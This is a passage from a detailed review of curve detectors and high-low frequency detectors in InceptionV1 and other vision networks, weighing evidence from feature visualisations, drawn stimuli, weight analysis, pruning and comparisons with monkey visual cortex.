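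In random samples of photographs from different parts of this range, the strongest responses come from curves that resemble the optimised image. Weak positive responses come from curves that are too flat or slightly rotated. Responses around zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the best orientation. The most negative responses come from curves more than 45 degrees away from it.

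Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so these samples alone can't rule out a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph is responsible, the researchers multiplied the activity of each mixed3a neuron by the weight that connects it to 3b:379. In the notation used earlier for a convolutional layer, the contribution of neuron i at offset d is

c_i(d) = w_ij(d) · x_i(p + d)

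and the sum of these contributions, plus a constant, is the value before the ReLU. (This is approximate for neurons whose branch contains a second ReLU.) The researchers then optimised an image to excite the contributing neurons in proportion to their contributions. For the clocks, this produced the curve of the rim.

One of the researchers also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. The images came in equal numbers from bins across the range of activations, and the labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated image" and "opposing curve", the last for curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but he had labelled many images that made the neuron fire as "unrelated". When the researchers looked at the contributions for these images, they often found faint curves that he had missed, partly because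 hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages.

The contribution images are weaker evidence of a curve than they appear, because they show what typically excites the mixed3a neurons involved, and some of those neurons are themselves curve detectors. If an early curve detector responded to something other than a curve, the resulting image would probably still show a curve.

Because strong responses are so rare, most of the neuron's activity by count is weak, and weak responses are where the labels are least reliable. The researchers therefore weighted each response by its size. If P(a) is the probability of activation a, the share of the neuron's expected activation that comes from curves is

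share = Σ_a a · P(a) · P(curve | a) / Σ_a a · P(a)

Expected activation weights how often a neuron responds by how strongly it responds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron gives a response of 50 at 1,000 places and 500 at another 100. Each group adds up to 50,000, so the two count equally. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the expected activation of 3b:379. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may be right, but 45 per cent is a large share, so the claim that the neuron has no second function is less secure than the claim that curves excite it.

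### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the whole family, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one of the detectors. They plotted each detector's response against orientation, which gives its tuning curve. Each curve is roughly Gaussian and peaks at the detector's preferred orientation. The tuning curves of the ten neurons sit side by side around the circle, so as one neuron stops firing, another starts. The test is persuasive because rotation changes the angle of each photograph but not its texture or content.

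For more control, the researchers drew arcs of varying orientation and curvature. These drawings raised the neurons' activations to as high as 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset, so a curve is enough to excite them without a clock face or a wheel around it. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference.

Each detector responds to curves with a wide range of radii, and tighter curves excite it over a wider range of rotations. This is because an arc that bends more contains more orientations, up to a full circle, which contains all of them. The detectors also respond partially to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius, in a narrow band of orientations.

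A unit that responds to edges and tolerates many radii might respond to any shape that points the right way. To test this, the researchers used angles as a control, because an angle can point in the same direction as a curve without bending smoothly. The detectors responded when either side of the angle lined up with part of their preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides fitted as closely as possible. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the strongest response grew at every stage. So straight edges and corners excite the neurons somewhat, but the response depends on how closely the shape approximates a curve. Olah and colleagues had summarised the same result a little more favourably in 2020, writing that the detectors do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

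### Fragile responses, gaps and combing

Changes to the drawn curves that are too small to notice can shift the response by several standard deviations, which appears as thin streaks in plots of the response against orientation and curvature. The researchers call the detectors "fragile and non-robust", and saw the same problem as early as the Gabor-like units of conv2d1. They varied only these two properties, and expect that changing every pixel freely would reveal worse problems. Calling 3b:379 a curve detector therefore describes its typical response well but doesn't reliably predict its exact response to any one drawing.

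The tuning curves of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b don't cover the circle evenly, leaving two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because mixed3b also has double curve detectors, which respond at two orientations and help fill the gaps. There is therefore little reason to expect the same family in another network to have ten neurons at matching angles.

A third oddity is visible in the optimised images. Small lines run perpendicular to the curve, both inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers call this combing and offer several explanations without choosing between them:

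- Many curves in photographs really do have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock.
- The detectors may also help to recognise fur.
- Perpendicular lines may contrast with the curve more strongly than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a side effect of an easy way to build the detector.

A curve detector should respond less when the curve is just one stripe in a texture of parallel stripes. Parallel lines could inhibit the curve detector directly, but that inhibition could grow without limit. Alternatively, a detector of perpendicular lines could slightly excite the curve detector, and parallel lines could switch that perpendicular detector off. Parallel stripes would then remove at most the small excitation that the perpendicular detector was supplying. As a side effect, perpendicular lines would excite the curve detector.

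Optimised images for curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365, show combing, a pattern of small lines perpendicular to the curve. Combing is stronger evidence that the detectors are alike than the curve itself, because people wouldn't expect a curve detector to respond to those lines. But this evidence depends on how far we can trust optimised images.

### Can feature visualisations mislead?

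The most direct criticism of feature visualisation comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant images, and they built networks in which this happens.

In one case they added a small circuit to InceptionV1 itself. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. A separate classifier E gives 1 when the input is a natural photograph and 0 when it is an image produced by optimisation. With a large constant k, the added circuit amounts to

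B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

When E = 1, the large negative term suppresses B, so A behaves exactly like the feather unit. When E = 0, it suppresses C instead, and A behaves like the doughnut unit. Visualising A produces a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to every unit in the last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

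Their other method needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added filters that stay inactive until the unit's response exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody tampered with the networks in the Circuits thread, so these constructions show only what is possible, and evidence from ordinary networks matters more. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if a visualisation of a "cat" unit explains how the network handles cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. They treated the similarity in activations between photographs of one class as the upper limit for a visualisation, and found that networks process visualisations largely along different paths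 from natural images. They also proved that visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general, though they still consider the method useful.

The objection is weak for InceptionV1's curve detectors, because photographs, rotations and drawings all lead to the same description as the optimised images. It applies more strongly to comparisons between networks, since two matching pictures from InceptionV1 and VGG19 are exactly what the definition describes.

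### Curve units in other convolutional networks

For this reason, the pictures that Olah and colleagues published from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 are the weakest kind of evidence, though they suggest where to look for curve detectors.

Feature visualisations can also fail to show a curve detector that exists. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, found a unit in VGG19 that responds to a circular pattern with rays coming off it. When they optimised a larger image to excite the unit at every position at once, the circular pattern vanished and the image looked like a field of oriented edges. Optimising a whole channel, as other researchers often do, has much the same effect. The rays resemble combing, although Cadena, Weis and colleagues did not investigate them as such.

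Cadena and colleagues studied both what excites a unit and what it ignores by optimising sets of images that differed as much as possible from one another while each driving the unit to at least 90 per cent of its maximum. Some units in VGG19 responded to a texture wherever its lines fell, while others needed a shape in a particular place but tolerated local distortions of it. The shape units, which include the circular one, were also common in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, but the texture units were almost absent there. This is weak evidence that curve detectors recur across networks, but the scarcity of texture units in ResNet-50 shows that early layers can differ in ways that a single best image per unit would not reveal.

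The evidence from ResNet18 is thinner still. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) studied how a network recognises the same thing at different sizes. He looked for channels in which the input that a shortcut carries past a block responds to a small version of a pattern and the block's own output responds to a larger version, so that their sum responds to both. In one block, 46 channels (about 18 per cent) met his criteria. He describes one of them, channel 215, as responding to a "complex curve".

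He identified the curve by eye, from optimised images and the nine photographs that activated the channel most. The numerical criteria concern scale and also depend on optimised images. We therefore don't know whether channel 215 has a preferred orientation, belongs to a family, or would respond to a drawn arc. If it is a curve detector, its tolerance of different sizes would come from a shortcut that InceptionV1 doesn't have.

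AlexNet is the exception among these networks, because researchers had already tested its units with drawn shapes before the Circuits thread began. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, borrowed their stimuli from experiments on monkeys. They showed the network 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, 362 images in all, and fitted every unit's responses with a model from neuroscience. For a point on the outline with curvature c, at angle a around the centre of the shape, the model's response is proportional to

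exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

The first factor is largest at the unit's preferred curvature μ_c and the second at its preferred angle μ_a. One unit in the second convolutional layer had a preferred angle of 135 degrees, a width σ_a of 23 degrees and a preference for sharply convex points. It responded best to shapes with a sharp bulge at the upper left. In the model, moving that bulge 46 degrees around the shape reduces the response to exp(−2), or about 14 per cent, of its maximum. The correlation between the model's predictions and the unit's actual responses was 0.78.

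Pospisil and colleagues included two controls that the 2020 pictures lack. After they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model can't fit arbitrary responses. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units reached a correlation of 0.5. None matched the best units of the trained network, so the architecture alone doesn't explain how well those units fit the model.

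This evidence is much stronger than a picture, but it concerns a slightly different feature. A sharp bulge on the outline of a small shape is closer to a corner than to the long, smooth arcs that most strongly activate InceptionV1's detectors. Some of AlexNet's units responded best to concave outlines. The study shows that AlexNet has units tuned to the curvature and direction of a boundary, but not that it has InceptionV1's family of curve detectors.

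### Curve features in vision transformers

The best behavioural match outside InceptionV1 comes from vision transformers, a very different architecture that uses attention to pass information between image patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines three of them: one trained on labelled images, one trained without labels (DINOv2) and one trained to match images with captions (CLIP).

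The features in this study are directions in a layer's activations rather than single neurons, which in vision transformers tend to respond to several unrelated things. To find these directions, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer. This second model reconstructs the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. The researchers annotated 200 directions per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 volunteers from outside the field found the directions easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons.

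Some feature directions in the second layer of the label-trained transformer looked like curve detectors. To test them, the researchers drew images with a curve in every patch, varied the curve's angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. Each feature responded around one angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles. The Circuits researchers used essentially the same test to compare curve families between layers, with similar results.

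However, the test has fewer controls. It used only curves, without straight lines or angles, and it took the strongest response over all patches and curvatures, which makes the tuning look as clean as possible. The study reports tuning curves for only one of the three transformers. For the other two, DINOv2 and CLIP, it shows example curve features and the earlier features that contribute to them.

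Size raises another doubt. This transformer's patches are 16 pixels wide, and features in its earliest layers depend heavily on the patch grid. A detector of L-shaped corners in the first layer, for instance, stops responding when the corner falls across two patches. The mixed3b detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Over a width of 16 pixels, such an arc departs from a straight line by

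60 − √(60² − 8²) ≈ 0.5 pixels

A curve must be much tighter to look curved within one patch. Based on size, the transformer's features may correspond better to the small curve units in conv2d2, whose receptive field is at most 19 pixels wide, than to the curve detector family in mixed3b.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* bases this evidence on the patches of real photographs that excite each feature most, rather than on optimised images. Citing Geirhos and colleagues, it says that optimised images work less well than natural images and are hard to interpret in transformers. The table compares the tests researchers applied in each network.

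| Network | What they examined | Drawn stimuli | Relies on optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Ten neurons in mixed3b | Curves, edges and angles | No |
| AlexNet (2018) | Neurons tuned to parts of an outline | 362 closed shapes | No |
| AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 (2020) | Neurons that look like curve detectors | None | Yes |
| VGG19 (2018) | A neuron tuned to a circular pattern | None | Yes |
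| ResNet18 | One "complex curve" channel | None | Largely |
| Label-trained vision transformer | Learned directions in the second layer | Curves only | No |

### Curve-selective cells in monkey visual cortex

Neuroscientists had found cells selective for curved contours in V4 long before the Circuits thread. V4 is an area of the visual cortex midway between the primary visual cortex, V1, and the areas that represent whole objects. Of the 118 V4 cells studied in *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex*, 16 per cent responded significantly more to concentric, radial or hyperbolic patterns than to straight stripes, and 8 per cent showed the opposite preference.

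Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet with shapes from Pasupathy and Connor's later recordings of 109 V4 neurons. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation* recounts that each neuron responded to a variety of very different shapes, but for most neurons the effective shapes had a similar piece of boundary in the same place. The model fitted the typical AlexNet unit slightly better than the typical V4 neuron, but after Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise in the neurons' responses, it fitted the V4 neurons better than the units in any layer of the network. V4 neurons also keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. Units in AlexNet's second layer did this poorly, and those in its fourth convolutional layer did it better.

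*How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* describes how researchers used natural images to reconstruct what cells in V1 and V4 respond to. They recovered straight contours for V1 cells and curved segments for V4 cells. The images had not been chosen for their curves, which addresses the worry that experimenters find curve-responsive cells because they show curved shapes. The progression from V1 to V4 resembles the one in InceptionV1, where Gabor-like filters come before curve detectors.

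Curve-selective cells also cluster. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) imaged patches of V4 less than a millimetre across whose neurons respond more to curved contours than to straight ones. They found smaller groups within these patches that favour circles or particular curve orientations. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports separate clusters for curves and for corners, which differ mainly in the smoothness of the contour. InceptionV1's curve detectors distinguish curves from corners less sharply, since their response rises gradually as a corner is rounded off.

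The resemblance to V4 neurons is limited. V4 neurons can be selective for the degree of curvature as well as its orientation, according to *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, whereas the mixed3b detectors accept a wide range of radii. V4 may show combing. One team optimised images to excite a single macaque V4 neuron and found that one of the most exciting was a round shape with lines sticking outwards, but the Circuits researchers call this evidence weak. V4 cells are also much more varied than the mixed3b family. Tang and colleagues found that even neighbouring neurons in a curvature domain differed substantially in the shapes they responded to, while InceptionV1's ten detectors behave almost like rotated copies of one another.

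## The wiring of curve detectors in InceptionV1

The Circuits researchers found that the weights behind InceptionV1's ten curve detectors have much the same rotational symmetry as the detectors' responses. They used those weights to trace a circuit from the Gabor-like filters of the first layer, through detectors for lines and small curves, to the curve detectors in mixed3b.

### From edges to arcs

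The complex Gabor units of conv2d1 respond to a short edge at one angle, whichever side is dark. The next layer, conv2d2, has a three-by-three window, so its units can combine edges at neighbouring positions. A unit that combines edges of the same angle lying end to end detects a line, while one that combines edges whose angle changes a little from one position to the next detects a tiny curve.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) classifies about a quarter of the 192 units in conv2d2 as line detectors. Unlike Gabor units, they respond more strongly to a single longer line than to a patch of stripes. Lines and curves are not cleanly separated at this layer, and a line detector still fires moderately when a small curve runs along its line.

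Line detectors also receive input from colour-contrast detectors. A change of colour across the line excites them, whatever the two colours are, and a change of colour along the line inhibits them. This probably helps explain why colour has so little effect on the later curve detectors.

| Layer | Units on the path to curves | What their weights combine |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor-like filters | Pixels |
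| conv2d1 | Complex Gabors | Gabor-like filters at one position |
| conv2d2 | Lines, concentric curves, combed edges | Edges at neighbouring positions |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors, lines | Lines and small curves |
| mixed3b | The ten curve detectors | Early curves and lines |

The researchers think the concentric curve units, which respond most strongly to several nested arcs, help the later detectors respond to curves of many radii. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, focuses on the last step in the table, from the early curve detectors in mixed3a to the full ones in mixed3b.

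### Reading a five-by-five grid

A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc of that orientation, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve at every point along a longer curve.

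Here is a made-up grid of this kind, from an early detector of arches to a later detector of arches.

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid from an early detector of bowls to the same later detector has negative weights along the arc. Suppose they are −2 at the same five positions. Suppose also that each early detector gives a response of 3 to its own kind of curve and an echo of 1 to the opposite kind. An arch that passes through all five positions then contributes

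5 × (2 × 3 − 2 × 1) = 20

to the later detector. A bowl that passes through three of the positions contributes

3 × (2 × 1 − 2 × 3) = −12

and the ReLU turns this into zero. Without the negative weights, the bowl would contribute 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the later detector would have an echo too. The negative weights are thus a plausible reason why the detectors in mixed3a have echoes and those in mixed3b don't.

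Early detectors with a slightly different orientation have lopsided grids of weights. The left shoulder of an arch faces up and to the left, like a small arch tilted to the left, so an early detector that prefers arches tilted this way should have its strongest positive weights on the left side of the grid. Olah and colleagues report that the positive weights are often strongest on the side that fits best.

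The grid is coarse compared with the curves. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart, so the centres of the outermost positions are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by

60 − √(60² − 16²) ≈ 2.2 pixels

or about a quarter of one step. For gentle curves, then, the position of the positive weights can't carry much of the information about bending. Most of it has to come from the early detectors, whose own receptive fields are up to 59 pixels wide.

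### Weights that rotate

If one detector's weights form an arch, those of the detector for bowls form a bowl, and the early curves that excite the one inhibit the other. The Circuits thread calls this symmetry equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, relate it to the definition in group theory, in which a function f is equivariant if

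f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is the picture around one position, f(x) is the list of ten responses from the curve detectors, and g is a rotation. On the left, g turns the picture. On the right, it moves each response along to the detector whose preferred orientation is that much further round. The equation holds if turning the picture has the same effect as relabelling the neurons.

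This rotational symmetry carries over from one layer to the next if the weights meet one condition. If T maps each feature to its rotated counterpart, the weights from an early feature a to a later feature b should match those from T(a) to T(b), once the grid of weights is rotated by the same angle. Engineers can build this condition into a network. InceptionV1's designers did not, but training by gradient descent produced weights that come close to meeting it.

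The rotational symmetry is only approximate. A square grid maps exactly onto itself only when turned in steps of 90 degrees. The four detectors that illustrate the circuit in the equivariance article are 90 degrees apart, so the full family of ten can't be evenly spaced, since even spacing would put them at multiples of 36 degrees. Olah and colleagues chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see, and they warn that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or a small exception of its own. The diagram therefore shows the circuit at its tidiest, and how well the explanation covers all ten detectors depends on how far the other six depart from it.

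Where the symmetry holds, someone who understands one detector's weights largely understands those of its neighbours. A pattern of positive weights in a single grid could be an accident, but chance is an unlikely explanation when the same pattern appears rotated to four different angles.

### The bottleneck product

Each grid that the thread displays is the product of the weights of two convolutions, and it leaves out the ReLU between them. In the branch of mixed3b that holds the curve detectors, the first convolution reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32 intermediate channels, by the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, and the five-by-five convolution turns those 32 into 96 neurons. If u_im is the weight from early neuron i to intermediate channel m, and v_mj(d) is the weight from m to later neuron j at offset d, the displayed weight is

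w_ij(d) = Σ_m u_im · v_mj(d)

Because the calculation leaves out the ReLU, a displayed weight can be right for some images and wrong for others, depending on which intermediate channels are active. Suppose an early neuron inhibits an intermediate channel with a weight of −2, and that channel inhibits the later neuron with a weight of −3. The product is +6, so the grid shows excitation. If other neurons are already driving the intermediate channel to 5, a response of 1 from the early neuron lowers it to 3. Its effect on the later neuron then goes from −15 to −9, so the later neuron gains 6. But if the intermediate channel was already silent, the ReLU keeps it at zero and the later neuron gains nothing.

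The curve pattern is probably real, since an error of this kind would be unlikely to produce arcs that rotate with the detector's orientation. But because of the error, the grids alone aren't enough to predict the size of a response.

The bottleneck also makes the grids in the diagrams less independent of one another than they look. An early neuron connects to 96 later neurons at 25 offsets each, which makes 2,400 displayed weights, but only 32 of the numbers that determine them are specific to that neuron.

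### Weights without an explanation

Each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 displayed weights, and the explanation based on early curves and lines covers only the large ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say that they see nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing, but that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

Looking at a detector's largest weights can't show whether its small weights matter, because that depends on how the small ones add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,900 small weights each contribute an amount of size 0.1. If the signs of these contributions vary independently, the typical size of the total is about 0.1 × √5,900 ≈ 7.7. If some kind of image gives them all the same sign, it is 590. In the first case the small weights add a little noise to the curve response, and in the second they could overwhelm it.

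Choosing which weights to examine is a problem. The diagrams in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* show the neurons in the previous layer with the strongest weights, and readers who suspect cherry-picking can click through to the top 50. This is a fair safeguard against biased examples, but it doesn't help if a connection's importance depends on something other than the size of its weight.

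### A network written by hand

If the researchers understood the circuit, they should have been able to build it. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe what he calls a clean-room reimplementation, with hundreds of neurons over five layers leading up to curve detectors. A small Python program set the weights according to the researchers' understanding of how edges make lines and lines make curves, without any training or weights copied from InceptionV1.

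*Curve Circuits* compares the hand-written curve detectors with the natural ones. The researchers drew curves over a range of radii and orientations, showed them to both networks, and plotted the detectors' responses side by side. They conclude that the artificial neurons "approximate" the natural ones. Olah and colleagues had earlier made a slightly stronger claim, that the hand-set weights significantly mimic the original detectors.

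The experiment shows that the explanation based on arcs of positive weights leaves out nothing essential to detecting curves, since a network built from it detects them. That network presumably lacks the long tail of small learned weights, because a short program sets its weights by rule. Those small weights are therefore probably not needed for the basic response to a drawn curve.

The hand-written network's agreement with InceptionV1 on drawn curves is weak evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves. Two networks can respond alike to these drawings but compute their responses differently, and the researchers designed theirs to respond to orientation and tolerate many radii, the two properties the drawings vary. Agreement on behavior they had not designed for would be stronger evidence. For example, the responses of InceptionV1's detectors sometimes jump when a curve changes imperceptibly.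 If a hand-written network had the same jumps in the same places, that would be hard to explain unless the wiring were similar too. The match is also only approximate, and the unexplained weights could be responsible for the remaining difference, whose size is unknown.

### Editing and pruning

A more direct test is to change InceptionV1's weights and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the slides, Olah gives two answers to how the group knew it wasn't fooling itself: this kind of editing and the hand-written network. His example of editing comes from much later in InceptionV1, where some neurons detect an animal's head and neck facing right. When the researchers removed the right-facing detector, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

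The result fits the account of that circuit, but it doesn't apply to curves. The curve explanation makes its own predictions. For example, if the negative weights from opposing early curves remove the echoes, setting those weights to zero should bring the echoes back in mixed3b.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, replaced human choice of weights with an automatic procedure. They pick one neuron and search for a small set of weight grids, which they call kernels, that is enough to reproduce its responses. Their preferred method gives each kernel the score

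S = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

Here a is what the kernel contributes at one position, and ∂f/∂a is how much the chosen neuron's response f changes when that contribution changes slightly. The product estimates how much f would change if the contribution were removed. They then keep the kernels with the highest scores and set the others to zero. They don't retrain the pruned network, so whatever it computes was already in the original.

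They ran the procedure on AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18, an Inception network and a second AlexNet that they had trained further with a penalty favouring few connections. In each network they randomly chose 60 neurons from the third convolutional layer onwards, scored the kernels using 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and kept between 0.1 and 99 per cent of the kernels that could affect each neuron. They judged each reduced circuit by the correlation between its responses and the neuron's original responses.

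In every network, scores based on gradients beat scores based on the size of the weights. The Circuits thread tends to start from the largest weights, which is sensible, but they are not a reliable guide to which kernels matter. A kernel with large weights can matter little because its input is rarely active or because the neurons it feeds have little influence on the one in question.

The number of kernels that can be removed depends heavily on the neuron. In the AlexNet trained for few connections, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 after losing half of their kernels. Below about a fifth of the kernels, the results varied widely. A few neurons still worked with 0.1 per cent, but at that level about 81 per cent of the circuits no longer had any unbroken path from the image to the neuron. In the most striking case, a neuron in AlexNet's third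 layer went from 12,864 kernels to 13 and still gave highly correlated responses. Its optimised image looks complicated, but the 13 kernels seem mostly to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre.

These numbers support the general idea that a small part of a network can account for most of what a neuron does. They are somewhat inflated, since Hamblin and colleagues measured the correlations on the same 2,000 photographs they had used to choose the kernels. Correlation also ignores scale, so a circuit whose responses are all half as large as the originals still scores a perfect 1. The results for the Inception network are medians over 60 random neurons, and Hamblin and colleagues don't identify any of them as curve detectors. The pruning shows that sparse circuits exist in networks like InceptionV1, but not that the sparse circuit for a curve detector is the one in the diagrams.

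### A circle detector in AlexNet

In the same study, Hamblin and colleagues also examined a neuron in the fourth convolutional layer of a different network, AlexNet, that appears to detect concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of varying radius and angle and found that the neuron responded positively to most of them. They then chose one arc that excited it strongly and pruned the network to preserve the neuron's response to that arc alone.

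The reduced circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle but no longer responded to arcs at other angles. Pruning for an arc at a different angle likewise preserved the response at that angle and removed it at the original one, and the two circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels. So this neuron seems to detect circles by combining arcs, with separate weights for arcs at different angles and shared weights for arcs of different sizes. The Circuits researchers describe a similar construction in InceptionV1, where curve detectors at many orientations combine into circle detectors.

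Right-angled corners inhibited the AlexNet neuron at every size and rotation, and this inhibition, too, came from separate sets of kernels for corners at different angles. InceptionV1's curve detectors, however, respond somewhat to corners. These results don't contradict each other, because the two neurons detect different things, but they show that describing a neuron as "built from curves" doesn't specify how it responds to corners. The study also didn't check whether the kernels for one arc run through a unit like InceptionV1's early curve detectors, with positive weights along the arc.

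They also do not report a control for the circle detector like the one they ran on another neuron, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. For that neuron, they pruned separately for each kind of picture and again for two random mixtures of both. The mixtures gave nearly identical circuits, as expected if the separation between terriers and cylinders was real.

### Curve wiring in other networks

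None of these studies matches early and late curve detectors across two networks and compares the weights connecting the early detectors to the late ones. The comparison that the Circuits researchers had planned never appeared in the thread. The case for a shared curve circuit therefore rests largely on shared features. The thread's evidence for high-low frequency detectors, in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, deals more directly with weights.

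After seeing equivariance form without help, Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which they forced half of the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They didn't try to tune the model, and they called its accuracy "abysmal". It still learned counterparts of several neuron families in mixed3b, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors of parting fur.

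They count this as a successful prediction, and it does suggest that curve detectors are useful enough to form under quite different constraints. The rotated copies are not evidence of this, because the model's design guarantees them. It also guarantees the rotating weights, which would appear even if the model built its curves by another method. The model did have to learn to detect curves, but the comparison there is between features, not circuits.

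### Where curve detectors sit

A network's architecture also affects where its features are located. In a mixed layer of InceptionV1, a neuron in one branch can't use another branch's results until the layer joins their outputs. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that related features tend to be in the same branch.

Curves are the most extreme case. By the researchers' count, mixed3b has 30 curve-related features, including circles, spirals and double curves as well as the curve detectors. All 30 are in the five-by-five branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be

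(96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451)

which is less than one in 10²⁰. The researchers sorted neurons into families by hand, and some of those judgements are debatable, but the odds are so long that a few mistakes would hardly matter.

A larger window helps detect long curves, so the size of the convolution might explain the clustering by itself. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the five-by-five branch in mixed3a has no curve detectors and specialises in colour instead, with all nine of the layer's detectors of black and white against colour. Since the two layers have fairly similar features at the same scale, window size can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that training reinforces small early differences. Once the first half of a branch has some features that are useful for curves, building more curve detectors from them in the second half becomes more useful,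 which in turn makes curve-related features more useful in the first half.

The best-supported pattern in other networks is a division in the first layer between black-and-white Gabor filters and colour detectors. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches to train the network on two graphics processors, and found the Gabor filters in one branch and the colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they train on scenes from Places instead of ImageNet. InceptionV1's first two layers are not split, but an analysis of the weights between them showed that the main difference in how neurons connect is also between colour and black and white, and the next seems to be frequency.

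The claim is much weaker for curves. Voss and colleagues say that branches which seem to specialise in curves are quite common, but they call this anecdotal, and they carefully characterised only the branch in mixed3b. In AlexNet's later layers, the grouping is too faint for them to be confident it was more than noise.

Later work with sparse autoencoders supports the pattern in part. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples from all five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, where similar features tend to appear in branches of the same window size. This extends the finding to deeper layers of InceptionV1, but not to other networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes autoencoders trained on single branches, the three-by-three branch for mixed3a and the five-by-five branch for mixed3b, but includes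 a later note that superposition across branches is much more significant than the method assumed. If so, the 30 neurons in one branch of mixed3b may not contain all of the layer's information about curves, and a circuit diagram confined to them would omit some of the wiring.

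## High-low frequency detectors and their wiring in several networks

Fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the one containing InceptionV1's main curve detectors, are high-low frequency detectors. Nobody in the Circuits group had predicted such a feature, and Olah and colleagues say these neurons confused them at first. The researchers compared this family across networks more thoroughly than any other in the Circuits thread, looking at weights as well as pictures.

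### What the fifteen neurons respond to

Frequency here means spatial frequency, the number of alternations between light and dark in a given width. Images optimised to excite the fifteen neurons all show a high-frequency pattern next to a low-frequency one. When the researchers optimised a set of images to excite one neuron, 3a:136, while differing from each other, the contrast in frequency remained in all of them. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the researchers think these lie outside the part of the receptive field that has real influence on the neuron.

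The photographs that most strongly activate 3a:136 often show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also fires for the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* distinguishes these neurons from boundary detectors because frequency can change where there is no object boundary.

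For a more controlled test, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images, and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies to check that a neuron's preferred orientation did not depend on one particular pair of patterns. Each neuron responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered all 360 degrees. As with curve detectors, the full circle is necessary because half a turn moves the fine detail to the other side.

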